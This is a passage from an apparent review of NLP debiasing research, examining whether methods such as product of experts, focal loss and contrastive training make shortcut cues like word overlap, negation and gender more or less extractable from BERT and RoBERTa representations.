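| Focal loss | Small sample | 4.1 | 57.1 | 3.9 | 38.4 |
| Focal loss | TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3 | 4.6 | 45.9 |
| Focal loss, joint | TinyBERT | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Product of experts, joint | TinyBERT | 4.2 | 73.1 | 4.3 | 27.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning already makes overlap much easier to extract, raising compression from 1.9 to 3.2, and every debiasing method raises it further. The model with the highest compression, 4.9, also improves from 38.9% to 74.0% accuracy on the matching HANS examples. The same model has the highest compression for subsequence, 4.7, and the largest gain on HANS, from 6.5% to 57.6%. Its overlap probe is 93.0% accurate, compared with 88.8% for the baseline, so the change would have looked small from probe accuracy alone. Overlap also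 became more extractable in the six of eight debiased models whose bias-only model received no overlap features.

The absolute compression values are probably too high. A probe that learns nothing should score about 1, but BERT with random weights scores between 1.37 and 1.48 on every cue. For negation in MultiNLI, it scores 1.48 even though the probe's accuracy is only 56.8%. A likely explanation is that the calculation mixes units. Machine learning software usually computes losses in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits, so dividing a code length in bits by a code length in nats would inflate every value by a factor of 1.44. The models would still rank in the same order, but a score of about 1.4 would mean that the probe found almost nothing.

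The HANS figures also need care, because they leave out the entailed half of the set and the baseline's 38.9% has a standard deviation of 18.8 points across seeds. HANS tests grammar that MultiNLI rarely contains, such as passives. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, found that an ordinary BERT got 12.9% of the non-entailed HANS examples right, but 82.5% of the non-entailed MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. Some of the improvement on HANS could therefore come from better handling of unusual sentences.

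These results also do not establish that the debiased models encode the cue without using it. The model with the highest compression still gets 26% of the non-entailed overlap examples and 42% of the subsequence ones wrong. Later versions of these methods leave a similar gap. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that a reweighted form of product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the whole of HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, where chance is 50%.

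### Negation, FEVER and the SNLI exceptions

Negation became more extractable in all 20 debiased models that Mendelson and Belinkov probed for it, but by very different amounts. On SNLI, compression rose from 3.48 in the baseline to between 4.41 and 5.24. The model that reached 5.24 used focal loss with a hypothesis-only bias model, and it also had the best score on SNLI-hard, 82.9% compared with the baseline's 80.5%.

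On FEVER, extractability rose only slightly, from 2.97 to at most 3.31, and four of the seven debiased models were within one standard deviation of the baseline. But six of the seven gained between 4.5 and 6.2 points on FEVER-Symmetric, so predictions can improve noticeably while extractability hardly changes. Confidence regularization raised neither by much.

On MultiNLI, compression for negation rose from 2.42 in the baseline to between 2.60 and 2.85 in the debiased models. It was highest with confidence regularization, which scored 76.6% on examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, slightly below the baseline's 76.7%. Two other debiased models also scored below the baseline, and negation was more extractable from all three. A debiasing loss can therefore make a cue more extractable even when it fails to make predictions more robust.

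The exceptions are two SNLI models. With confidence regularization, compression fell from 4.6 to 4.2 for overlap and from 5.4 to 4.4 for subsequence. With focal loss and a separately trained TinyBERT, it fell to 4.1 and 4.5, though the same design reached 4.8 and 4.6 on MultiNLI. Both models still beat the baseline on HANS. Of the other SNLI models, only the one using focal loss with overlap features clearly exceeds the baseline in extractability, at 5.8 and 6.7. The rest are within about one standard deviation of the baseline, although Mendelson and Belinkov write that most of the other SNLI models largely surpass it. In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) later found that the older losses raised extractability on all three datasets, including SNLI, while their own contrastive method lowered it.

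### The focusing parameter and the general linguistic probes

The debiased models in the table differ in several ways. To vary only the strength of debiasing, Mendelson and Belinkov trained focal-loss models on MultiNLI with a TinyBERT-style bias model, setting the focusing parameter $\gamma$, the exponent in the loss, to 1, 2, 3 or 4. Compression rose with $\gamma$ for both overlap and subsequence.

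This sweep is better evidence for a trend than the comparison across methods, because the loss and the bias-only model stay the same. It relates extractability to how strongly the training discourages the shortcut, but it has no HANS scores to relate extractability to robustness. In the main table, the model with the highest compression used $\gamma = 1$, while the focal-loss model just behind it used $\gamma = 2$.

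Debiasing might also make every property of a sentence easier to extract, in which case the rise would have little to do with shortcuts. Mendelson and Belinkov checked this with nine tasks from SentEval, a standard collection of linguistic probes, including the tense of the main verb, whether the subject is singular or plural, and whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. The table gives compression for the fine-tuned baseline and the average compression for eight debiased MultiNLI models.

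| Property | Fine-tuned baseline | Debiased average |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped neighbouring words | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| Swapped clauses | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| Number of the object | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| A replaced noun or verb | 1.44 | 1.45 |
| Tense | 2.38 | 2.52 |
| Sentence length | 1.49 | 2.24 |
| Number of the subject | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Top-level sentence structure | 2.41 | 2.47 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 1.53 | 1.56 |

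Of these nine properties, only sentence length changes much, but the baseline's standard deviation for it is 1.2, so little can be concluded from that change. The other eight rise by 1% to 7%. Overlap and subsequence rise by about 34% on average over the eight MultiNLI models, clearly more than a general improvement in the representation would explain. The evidence is weaker for negation in MultiNLI, which rises by about 12% on average, not far above the 7% for the number of the subject.

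### Does extractability rise with robustness?

For each cue and dataset, Mendelson and Belinkov computed the Pearson correlation between a model's gain on the challenge set and its compression. Six of the seven correlations are positive, which is their evidence that more successful debiasing makes a cue more accessible. But each correlation covers only six to eight models, and with so few points, unrelated quantities often correlate strongly by chance. The last column of the table gives the 5% critical value, which the correlation between two unrelated quantities would exceed, in either direction, only 5% of the time.

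| Cue | Training data | Models | Correlation | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | SNLI | 6 | 0.757 | 0.811 |
| Negation | MultiNLI | 7 | −0.257 | 0.754 |
| Negation | FEVER | 7 | 0.289 | 0.754 |
| Overlap | SNLI | 7 | 0.752 | 0.754 |
| Overlap | MultiNLI | 8 | 0.358 | 0.707 |
| Subsequence | SNLI | 7 | 0.672 | 0.754 |
| Subsequence | MultiNLI | 8 | 0.626 | 0.707 |

None of the seven correlations reaches its critical value, although overlap in SNLI misses by only 0.002. Four would pass a one-sided test, two of them barely. That test would be appropriate if Mendelson and Belinkov had predicted a positive correlation, but they describe the finding as counter-intuitive. The published averages for subsequence in SNLI also give a correlation of about 0.57, lower than the reported 0.672.

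Six positive correlations out of seven are weaker evidence than they may seem. If the correlations were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, six or more would be positive about 6% of the time. The true figure is higher because the correlations are not independent. For example, the overlap and subsequence probes for a given dataset use the same models.

On MultiNLI, the trend for overlap and subsequence depends on the two models that combine focal loss with TinyBERT. Without them, the published averages give a correlation of about −0.4 for overlap and about zero for subsequence. Removing the most robust models after seeing the results isn't a fair test of the claim, but since the trend disappears without them, it could easily be specific to one loss and one bias-only model.

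The rise over the fine-tuned baseline is better supported. Compression is higher than the baseline's in 46 of the 50 comparisons, and the four exceptions are all in SNLI. The comparisons share baselines and models, so they amount to fewer than 50 independent tests. But for overlap and subsequence in MultiNLI, all 16 differences are at least two of the baseline's standard deviations, and for negation in SNLI all six are at least three. The data support the claim that training with these losses usually leaves a known cue at least as extractable as ordinary fine-tuning does, and often more so. This is narrower than Mendelson and Belinkov's summary, which is that unbiased predictions imply biased representations.

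### Why a debiasing loss can make a cue more extractable

The product-of-experts formula provides one possible reason for the rise. The explanation below is based on the formulas alone, and its example outputs are hypothetical.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, give the main model that minimises the product-of-experts loss. Training fits the product of the two models to the true probabilities $p(y \mid x)$, so the ideal main model $m^*$ supplies whatever the bias-only model $b$ leaves out:

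$$m^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{p(y \mid x)}{b(y \mid x^b)}$$

As before, $x^b$ is the cue and $x^{-b}$ is everything else in the input. Suppose that the bias-only model is exactly right about the cue, so that $b(y \mid x^b) = p(y \mid x^b)$, and that the labels are equally common. Bayes' rule then gives

$$m^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x^{-b})\;\frac{p(x^b \mid y,\, x^{-b})}{p(x^b \mid y)}$$

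If the cue and the other evidence are independent given the label, the fraction equals 1, so the ideal main model is $p(y \mid x^{-b})$ and can ignore the cue. Otherwise, the fraction depends on $x^b$, and the main model has to compute the cue to get its own output right.

Take two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and a bias-only model that gives entailment a probability of 0.9 when there is overlap and 0.5 when there is none. Now consider two sentence pairs with the same other evidence, one with overlap and one without. Suppose the true probability of entailment is 0.8 for the pair with overlap and 0.5 for the other. For the pair with overlap, the ideal main model must output

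$$\frac{0.8/0.9}{0.8/0.9 + 0.2/0.1} \approx 0.31$$

For the pair without overlap, the main model must output 0.5. The two pairs differ only in overlap, so a main model that can't detect overlap can't produce both values. Under independence, the true probability for the overlapping pair would have been 0.9, and the main model could have output 0.5 for both. In the example, overlap is weaker evidence than the bias-only model's output implies, and the main model has to correct for the difference.

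Real sentences probably break the independence assumption often. Whether "The doctor paid the actor" follows from a premise with the same words depends on who did what in the premise, so word order and overlap must be interpreted together. Clark and colleagues warned that the assumption would often be too strong, and on their synthetic dataset the main model did learn to offset the bias-only model.

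They also proposed a variant, learned-mixin, which raises the bias-only probabilities to a power $g(x)$ so that the main model can adjust their influence for each input. On the same synthetic data, $g$ was about 0 when the cue token was random and 1.9 when it was informative. When the token was random, the main model gave the indicated label an average probability of 34.5%, close to the unbiased 33%. But $g$ is a function of the main model's last hidden layer, so that layer must still encode when the cue is reliable. Better predictions from this variant would not imply that its representation contains less information about the shortcut.

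The bias-only model can also be wrong about the cue. Suppose overlapping pairs are entailments 80% of the time, but the bias-only model gives them an entailment probability of 0.9. The main model then has to lower its own output on overlapping pairs, even if the independence assumption holds. Xiong and colleagues found that the bias-only models commonly used for MultiNLI and FEVER give inaccurate probabilities, so this error may often cause the main model to track the cue.

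The other two losses similarly require the main model to represent overlap. Under debiased focal loss, the ideal main model is proportional to $p(y \mid x)\,(1-b(y \mid x^b))^\gamma$. With two labels and $\gamma = 1$, this gives the same outputs as product of experts, 0.31 and 0.5 in the example. At $\gamma = 2$, the ideal output for the overlapping pair drops to about 0.05, while the other stays at 0.5. The overlapping pair's output would be 0.1 even under independence. At this setting, the ideal main model therefore treats overlap as evidence against entailment, which requires a clear representation of overlap.

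This would fit the rise in compression with $\gamma$. It might also explain some of the focal-loss models' high HANS scores, because a model that rejects overlapping pairs does well on the non-entailed half. Accuracy on the entailed half would help to test this, but Mendelson and Belinkov do not report it.

For confidence regularization, suppose the teacher gives entailment a probability of 0.90 on two entailed pairs and splits the rest equally between the other labels. If the bias-only model gives entailment 0.9 on the pair with overlap and 0.3 on the other, the main model's targets for entailment are about 0.40 and 0.79. To match both, the main model has to tell the pairs apart by their overlap.

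### Cues that the task needs

A cue that is easier to extract is not necessarily a defect. Mendelson and Belinkov point out that their negation probe checks only whether certain words are present, and not for finer information about what a negation means, which could help a model generalise. They also suggest that the result could be alarming in the case of social bias, though later experiments on gender and race found the opposite pattern.

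Joshi and colleagues use the point about useful cues to explain the probing results. They classify cues by whether changing them changes the correct label. Replacing a director's name in a film review does not change the sentiment, so the name is irrelevant. Removing "not" from "The differential will not grow" can change the label from contradiction to a different one, so a model needs to detect the word, although the word alone does not determine the label. Word overlap is similar, because replacing a shared word with an unrelated one usually changes the label. On this account, overlap and negation stay in the representation because the model needs to combine them with other evidence, and a probe that detects a combination such as "not good" also detects "not".

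Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on artificial sequences of ten symbols, using a small LSTM. The cue was the presence of the symbol 2. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two symbols were identical, so the cue was irrelevant. In the other, a 2 reversed the label, so the model needed the cue. They then varied how strongly the cue correlated with the label in the training data. The needed cue stayed highly extractable even with no correlation, while the irrelevant one became less extractable as the correlation weakened.

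They also trained RoBERTa-large, a larger successor to BERT, on MultiNLI. For the irrelevant cue, they added "!!" to the end of some hypotheses so that 90% of the marked examples were neutral. Besides product of experts and focal loss, they tried subsampling, which drops training examples until the cue no longer predicts the label. The table gives the compression for each cue.

| Training | Word overlap | Added "!!" |
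|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

Subsampling left overlap about as extractable as before, with a compression of 3.6, even though overlap no longer predicted the label. The explanation from need predicts this result, but it accounts only for the cue staying in the representation. Compression rose noticeably only under product of experts and focal loss, the two methods whose formulas can require the main model to compensate for a bias-only model. The comparison covers one model and one dataset, and the gap between 3.6 and 3.9 is not large, but it suggests that the extra extractability comes from the loss function rather than from debiasing in general.

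The punctuation results fit less well with Joshi and colleagues' conclusion that an irrelevant cue becomes harder to extract after debiasing. Only subsampling made the marks much harder to extract, and the probe still detected them with 97.7% accuracy afterwards. Under product of experts, compression fell only from 47.6 to 42.9. The researchers added the marks to existing sentences, so the marks should be nearly independent of the rest of the text given the label, and the ideal main model could ignore them. But product of experts has no term that penalises the encoder for representing a cue its output layer ignores, so once the main model stops using the marks, training does little to remove them from its vectors.

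## Contrastive training that makes the cues harder to extract

Lyu and colleagues consider it a defect that a debiased model's vectors still contain the cue. They argue that reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization only adjust the probability of a label given the cue. A model debiased this way still detects "nobody" in a hypothesis, but treats it as weaker evidence of contradiction. Its predictions would not reveal that it still detects the word. For example, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reports that debiasing lowered agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.00%, which could happen whether or not the model still represents the cue.

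Lyu and colleagues also blame the leftover features for the accuracy that debiased models lose on ordinary test data, but their own results don't fit this well. Confidence regularization makes the cues more extractable than the other two methods do, yet it scores 84.15% on the MultiNLI development set, compared with 84.16% for ordinary BERT. A better reason to make a cue less extractable is that the shortcut might then be less likely to return when someone trains the model further. The inference rests on earlier work, cited in the text-retrieval study *MultiContrievers* (2024), that found models rely on spurious features when these are very extractable.

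### How debiasing contrastive learning works

A contrastive loss pulls the vectors of some pairs of examples together and pushes those of other pairs apart. The ordinary supervised version chooses pairs by label alone. Examples with the same label often share a cue, so a model can reduce this loss by using the cue. Lyu and colleagues propose debiasing contrastive learning, which selects pairs for which the cue is misleading.

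The first step is to train TinyBERT on the whole training set as the bias-only model. Whenever it gives a wrong label a probability of at least 0.6, the example goes into a separate pool. Such an example probably contains a cue that points to the wrong label, such as the word "nobody" in an entailed hypothesis.

Each training example then serves as an anchor. The method takes 150 examples from the pool that have the anchor's label but are least similar to it, and pulls their vectors towards the anchor's. It pushes away the differently labelled example that is closest to the anchor in the bias-only model's vectors, along with other differently labelled examples from a queue of recent vectors. Lyu and colleagues found that how easily cues can be extracted changes during training, so they repeat the search for the closest example at every epoch with that epoch's saved bias-only model.

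Suppose the anchor has the premise "The doctor and the actor danced" and the hypothesis "The actor danced", an entailment with complete word overlap. A good example to pull closer would be "The theatre stood empty" with "Nobody was inside", which is also an entailment but has a negation word and no overlap. A good example to push away would be "The doctor near the actor danced" with "The actor danced", which has complete overlap but is not an entailment. An encoder that arranged its vectors by overlap would place the anchor far from the first example and close to the second, so its loss would be high.

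Let $z_i$ be the anchor's vector, $P_i$ the examples to pull closer and $N_i$ the examples to push away. The contrastive loss and the total loss are

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in N_i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}, \qquad L = 0.9\,L_{\text{CE}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{con}}$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy. A second, slowly changing copy of the encoder computes $z_j$ and $z_k$, which keeps the stored vectors comparable. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.04, so if one negative's dot product with the anchor is 0.1 higher than another's, it counts about 12 times as much in the sum. The loss therefore concentrates on the differently labelled examples that the encoder finds most similar. This may be why a single deliberately chosen negative raised accuracy on HANS from 65.79% to 68.30%, while using up to 20 of them brought no further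 gain.

### Compression under the old and new methods

Lyu and colleagues measured compression for the same three cues as Mendelson and Belinkov. Lower values mean that a cue is harder to extract.

| Model | MultiNLI overlap | MultiNLI subsequence | MultiNLI negation | SNLI overlap | SNLI subsequence | SNLI negation | FEVER negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned baseline | 3.29 | 3.21 | 2.44 | 4.39 | 5.10 | 4.08 | 2.57 |
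| Reweighting | 3.68 | 3.66 | 2.53 | 4.72 | 5.44 | 4.17 | 2.68 |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 3.82 | 2.47 | 4.78 | 5.14 | 4.28 | 2.77 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.34 | 4.03 | 2.70 | 5.20 | 5.67 | 4.78 | 2.82 |
| Contrastive | 2.79 | 2.76 | 1.88 | 3.14 | 3.44 | 2.25 | 2.21 |

The three older methods raised compression in all 21 comparisons, although five of the increases are smaller than the baseline's standard deviation. This replicates Mendelson and Belinkov's finding with newly trained models. It also compares the losses more cleanly, because every debiased model used the same bias-only model. The replication is not fully independent, since Lyu and colleagues point to Mendelson and Belinkov's code for the probing, and an error there would affect both papers.

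The two studies disagree on two SNLI results. Confidence regularization lowered compression for overlap and subsequence in the earlier study but raised it for both in this one. The earlier study used a BERT trained on a small sample as the bias-only model, which may explain the difference.

Contrastive training lowered compression for every cue on every dataset, so a rise in extractability is not an unavoidable result of debiasing.

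### Accuracy on the challenge sets

The table gives accuracy in percent. The Scramble Test contains sentence pairs with changed word order, on which the overlap shortcut fails.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble Test | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned baseline | 84.16 | 61.22 | 90.61 | 72.74 | 87.06 | 56.53 | 63.84 |
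| Reweighting | 82.56 | 66.18 | 86.44 | 80.30 | 83.45 | 61.56 | 67.33 |
| Product of experts | 81.62 | 67.27 | 83.69 | 79.51 | 82.23 | 62.19 | 67.36 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.15 | 64.89 | 90.56 | 83.21 | 85.31 | 59.69 | 64.75 |
| Contrastive | 84.19 | 68.30 | 90.64 | 86.40 | 87.12 | 63.27 | 68.45 |

The contrastive model has the best score on every challenge set and loses nothing on the ordinary development sets. Its lead over product of experts on HANS is only about one point and may come from tuning. Lyu and colleagues also tried four other thresholds for the pool and four other numbers of examples to pull closer, and all eight alternatives scored below product of experts (67.27%). If the researchers chose their settings using HANS, the comparison favours their method.

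Among the debiased models on MultiNLI, the one with the lowest compression for overlap did best on HANS, and the one with the highest did worst. Mendelson and Belinkov had reported a weak trend in the opposite direction. Four models are too few to establish a new trend, but these results don't support the idea that greater robustness requires a more extractable cue.

### Reduced but not removed

Contrastive training reduced the shortcut features but did not remove them. A feature is reduced if a probe needs more data or makes more errors in predicting it, and removed if no probe of a given type does better than it could if the feature were absent. A linear probe still detected overlap in the contrastive MultiNLI model with 85.35% accuracy, compared with 88.84% for the fine-tuned baseline and 50% for guessing.

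Pretrained BERT is another useful reference point because it has not yet learned the task or its shortcuts. Mendelson and Belinkov's probe detected overlap in it with 77.4% accuracy and a compression of 1.9. Contrastive training therefore undid about a third of the increase in compression that fine-tuning had caused. For negation in MultiNLI, where pretrained BERT has a compression of 1.57, contrastive training undid about two-thirds of the increase. These comparisons are rough because the models come from different studies, but the two fine-tuned baselines have very similar compression on MultiNLI.

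If a model is good at the task, it may be impossible to bring the probe's accuracy down to 50%. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, about 89% of the fully overlapping pairs in MultiNLI are entailments, compared with roughly a third of the other pairs. Even if a vector encoded only the correct label, a probe that answered "overlap" for every entailment would be right about 78% of the time on balanced data. This estimate is rough, because the probing set contains almost four times as many overlapping pairs as McCoy and colleagues counted, but it suggests that 85.35% is closer to the lowest achievable accuracy than a comparison with 50% implies.

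Lyu and colleagues did not test whether a retrained output layer would relearn the shortcut. It could, because a linear probe can still detect overlap in the vectors.

They also plotted the vectors of 200 HANS examples in two dimensions, and the entailed and non-entailed examples were easier to separate after contrastive training. But all 200 examples have overlap, so the plot can't show how clearly the vectors distinguish pairs with overlap from pairs without it.

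### Is the choice of pairs responsible?

The drop in compression could be a side effect of the contrastive loss. Any contrastive loss that pulls together examples with the same label discards differences between them, which might make every property except the label harder to extract. Mendelson and Belinkov used general linguistic probes to check for a similar effect, but Lyu and colleagues did not, and they report only accuracy for their ablations, which remove parts of the method in turn. When pairs were chosen by label alone, the model scored 63.24% on HANS, only about two points above ordinary BERT, so the choice of pairs clearly matters for predictions.

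*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) made the missing comparison on images. It used a similar pairing rule, with an ordinarily trained model's predictions as a stand-in for the cue. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background (water or land) matches the bird in 95% of the pictures. The estimated mutual information between the representation and the background was 4.84 on the paper's scale when the researchers chose pairs by label alone, and 0.02 with the full pairing rule, while information about the type of bird hardly changed. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 62.3% to 88.5%. Contrastive training alone therefore does not remove a cue, at least in this dataset.

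A background is easier to remove than word overlap because it is irrelevant to identifying the bird. But even irrelevant cues can remain. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender, the same method only reduced the information about gender from 3.22 to 1.45.

In *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2021) probed text classifiers before and after contrastive training. Their loss pulls together examples with the same task label and pushes apart examples that share a protected attribute such as race or gender, so it needs labels for the attribute. In a sentiment classifier for tweets, a linear probe's accuracy at predicting the author's race (estimated from dialect) fell from 85.75% to 55.75%, where chance is 50%. Three adversaries trained to differ from one another reduced it only to 81.98%. But Shen and colleagues tested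 only linear probes, and a nonlinear network had recovered cues that Stacey and colleagues' adversaries hid from linear probes.

Making features harder to extract did not always make predictions fairer. When the task was to predict a person's profession from a short biography, the probe's accuracy for gender fell from 99.24% to 75.20%, but the gap between men and women in the share of correct predictions barely changed, from 16.68 to 16.83 points.

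Shen and colleagues also came close to running a retraining test. In one variant, they trained the encoder with the contrastive losses alone, then trained a new classifier on its output, using tweets in which race and sentiment were strongly correlated. Using race would have helped the new classifier fit these tweets, but it mostly did not do so. The gap between groups was 14.40 points, compared with 40.21 after ordinary training and 13.92 when the encoder and classifier were trained together. On the biographies, the same variant more than halved the gap, to 7.35 points, but accuracy fell from 82.19% to 56.57%, so the encoder had lost much of the information the task needed.

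### Representation methods without a probe

Several later methods also target the representation, but the evidence for them is mostly accuracy. In *Kernel-Whitening*, Gao, Dou and colleagues (2022) try to make the entries of BERT's sentence vector statistically independent. Ordinary whitening rotates and rescales vectors so that their entries are uncorrelated. The kernel version first maps the vectors to new features, in which nonlinear dependences appear as ordinary correlations, then weights the training examples to reduce those correlations. With 384 dimensions, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 70.9% on HANS and from 55.2% to 66.2% on version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric.

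Gao and colleagues report that the covariance between features fell during training, but they neither probed for a cue nor tested for relearning. Low covariance is not evidence that a cue is gone. If whitening turns $z$ into $z' = Wz$ and $W$ is invertible, a linear probe on $z$ has an exact equivalent on $z'$:

$$Az + c = (AW^{-1})z' + c$$

The kernel version is nonlinear and reduces the number of dimensions, so it could lose information about a cue, but only a probe would show whether it does. Dou, Zheng and colleagues (2022) use a related technique in *Decorrelate Irrelevant, Purify Relevant* and acknowledge that the irrelevant features still exist after decorrelation.

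In *Less is Better*, Wu and Gui (2022) compress BERT's vector into a much smaller one. They argue that this removes shortcut features as redundant, because examples without the bias do not share them. Accuracy on HANS rose from 61.2% to 71.3%. But their method also trains the small vector to reconstruct the original, so a cue that the original encodes strongly could easily survive. Wu and Gui did not probe for surviving cues or test for relearning.

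In *CURE*, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) target topics that act as shortcuts, such as food in restaurant reviews, which a sentiment classifier may take as a sign of a positive review. They train a classifier to predict the topic from a language model's vector and then freeze it. They then train a small network, the content extractor, to change the vector until the topic classifier gives every topic the same probability. A second network must reconstruct the original vector from the changed one, to keep the extractor from discarding other information. Finally, they train a debiasing layer to produce similar outputs for the original and changed vectors, and a sentiment classifier that uses those outputs. On film reviews with balanced topics, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 78.83% to 83.50%.

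This design has the same weakness as adversarial training, made worse because the topic classifier stays frozen while the extractor learns and so can't adapt. The reconstruction requirement also makes hiding more likely. If a network can rebuild the original vector accurately, the changed vector must still contain the topic, since the original did. Kocak and colleagues observe that both training objectives converge and take this as a sign that topic and content are partly separable. However, the objectives would also converge if the extractor had re-encoded the topic in a form the frozen classifier could not read. A new topic classifier trained on the debiased vectors could distinguish the two explanations, but Kocak and colleagues do not report one, and they did not test for relearning.

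## Gender debiasing and what returns when the output layer is retrained

The idea that debiasing hides a feature instead of removing it is best known from work on gender in word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested two methods for making these vectors gender-neutral and could still recover most of the gender associations afterwards. Later experiments retrained the output layer of fine-tuned models, and the amount of bias that returned depended heavily on how the researchers had changed the training data.

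### Gender in word embeddings

Both methods define a word's gender bias as its projection on a gender direction, roughly the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) take trained word vectors and set this projection to zero for every word except those that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". Zhao and colleagues (2018) train new vectors that concentrate gender information in the last entry of each vector, which users can drop.

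Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words according to the original vectors, and had a clustering algorithm sort their debiased vectors into two groups without gender labels. With Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, the groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. With Zhao and colleagues' method, the match was 85.6%, compared with 100% for ordinary vectors.

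A classification test gave similar results. Gonen and Goldberg trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000, where guessing would score 50%. After Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiasing, the classifier predicted the words' original bias with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25%. With Zhao and colleagues' vectors, its accuracy was 96.53%, compared with 98.65% for ordinary vectors.

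Removing one direction changes little because two words' similarity depends on all the others too. If $g$ is a vector of length one along the gender direction, debiasing turns $w$ into $w' = w - (w\cdot g)g$, and the similarity of two debiased words is

$$w'\cdot v' = w\cdot v - (w\cdot g)(v\cdot g)$$

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.60 and each has a projection of 0.2 on the gender direction. Debiasing lowers their similarity only to 0.56. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Across a list of professions, the number of male-biased words among a profession's nearest neighbours still correlated at 0.606 with the profession's original bias, down from 0.747 before debiasing.

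These tests use the most extreme words in the vocabulary, including "breastfeeding", "petite" and "burly". Good vectors should probably group some of these words by meaning alone, so the scores may overstate how much unwanted bias remains. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a classifier for job applications could pick up the remaining associations, but they did not train one.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

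Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict a person's profession from a biography. Their dataset contains almost 400,000 biographies, with men and women unevenly spread across professions. For example, 15% of the software engineers are women.

The training data was debiased in three ways. Subsampling drops biographies until each profession has as many women as men, and oversampling repeats biographies to reach the same balance. Scrubbing keeps every biography but deletes first names and words such as "she", "husband" and "Mrs". Every model was tested on a set with equal numbers of women and men in each profession.

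Orgad and colleagues' main measure of bias starts from the true-positive gap, which is the share of women in a profession whom the model classifies correctly, minus the same share for men. They then correlate the gaps with the percentage of women in each profession in the original training data. A correlation near 1 means that the model recognises women best, relative to men, in the professions where women are common. The correlation can stay high even if all the gaps shrink, so it is also useful to measure the size of the gaps. The sufficiency gap measures how much the true professions of people who get the same prediction depend on their gender, and is zero if there is no dependence.

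To measure extractability, Orgad and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the gender of a biography's subject from the vector that the output layer receives. For the retraining test, they froze the encoder and trained a new output layer on the original biographies, which still had gender words and uneven numbers of men and women. If bias returns in this test, the new layer has relearned it from biased data, using information that the encoder still provides. The table gives averages over ten fine-tuned models per method.

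| Training data | Compression for gender | Correlation before retraining | Correlation after | Sufficiency gap before retraining | Sufficiency gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 9.45 | 9.70 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 1.22 | 8.37 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 8.32 | 10.91 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 4.93 | 5.24 |

Subsampling looked like the best method until the output layer changed. It cut the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32 without any loss of accuracy, but a new output layer brought it back to 0.70. On both measures, about 84% of the improvement over the undebiased model disappeared. (Orgad and colleagues' summary table prints 1.32 for the subsampled model's sufficiency gap after retraining, but their full results give 8.37, in line with the other measures.)

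A control experiment shows that an output layer can produce this kind of debiasing by itself. Orgad and colleagues froze the pretrained RoBERTa encoder and trained only an output layer. The correlation was 0.84 when they trained it on the original biographies and 0.16 when they trained it on subsampled ones. Both models used the same encoder, and gender was very easy to extract from it, with a compression of 10.12. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the encoder from the subsampled model's low correlation.

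In the control, a new output layer trained on balanced biographies gave fairly even predictions, even on the encoder with the most extractable gender information. The subsampled model is therefore a risk mainly for people who assume its encoder is already debiased and reuse it with ordinary, unbalanced data, perhaps for another task.

### Scrubbing and oversampling

The effect of scrubbing lasted much better through retraining, although the correlation barely shows this because scrubbing had only lowered it from 0.76 to 0.70. The sufficiency gap is more informative, since scrubbing roughly halved it and nearly all of that reduction remained after retraining. The new output layer was trained on biographies containing "she" and "Mrs", but it still did not become as biased as the undebiased model.

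A probe could still predict gender from the scrubbed model's vectors with 68.8% accuracy, compared with 90.7% on the original data. To find out why, Orgad and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier to predict gender from scrubbed biographies. It relied partly on words linked to male- or female-dominated professions, but wording also differed by gender within a profession. Among nurses, for instance, "midwife" was a sign of a woman and "emergency" of a man. Orgad and colleagues argue that subsampling did more for the predictions because scrubbing removes explicit gender words but leaves these correlations in the data.

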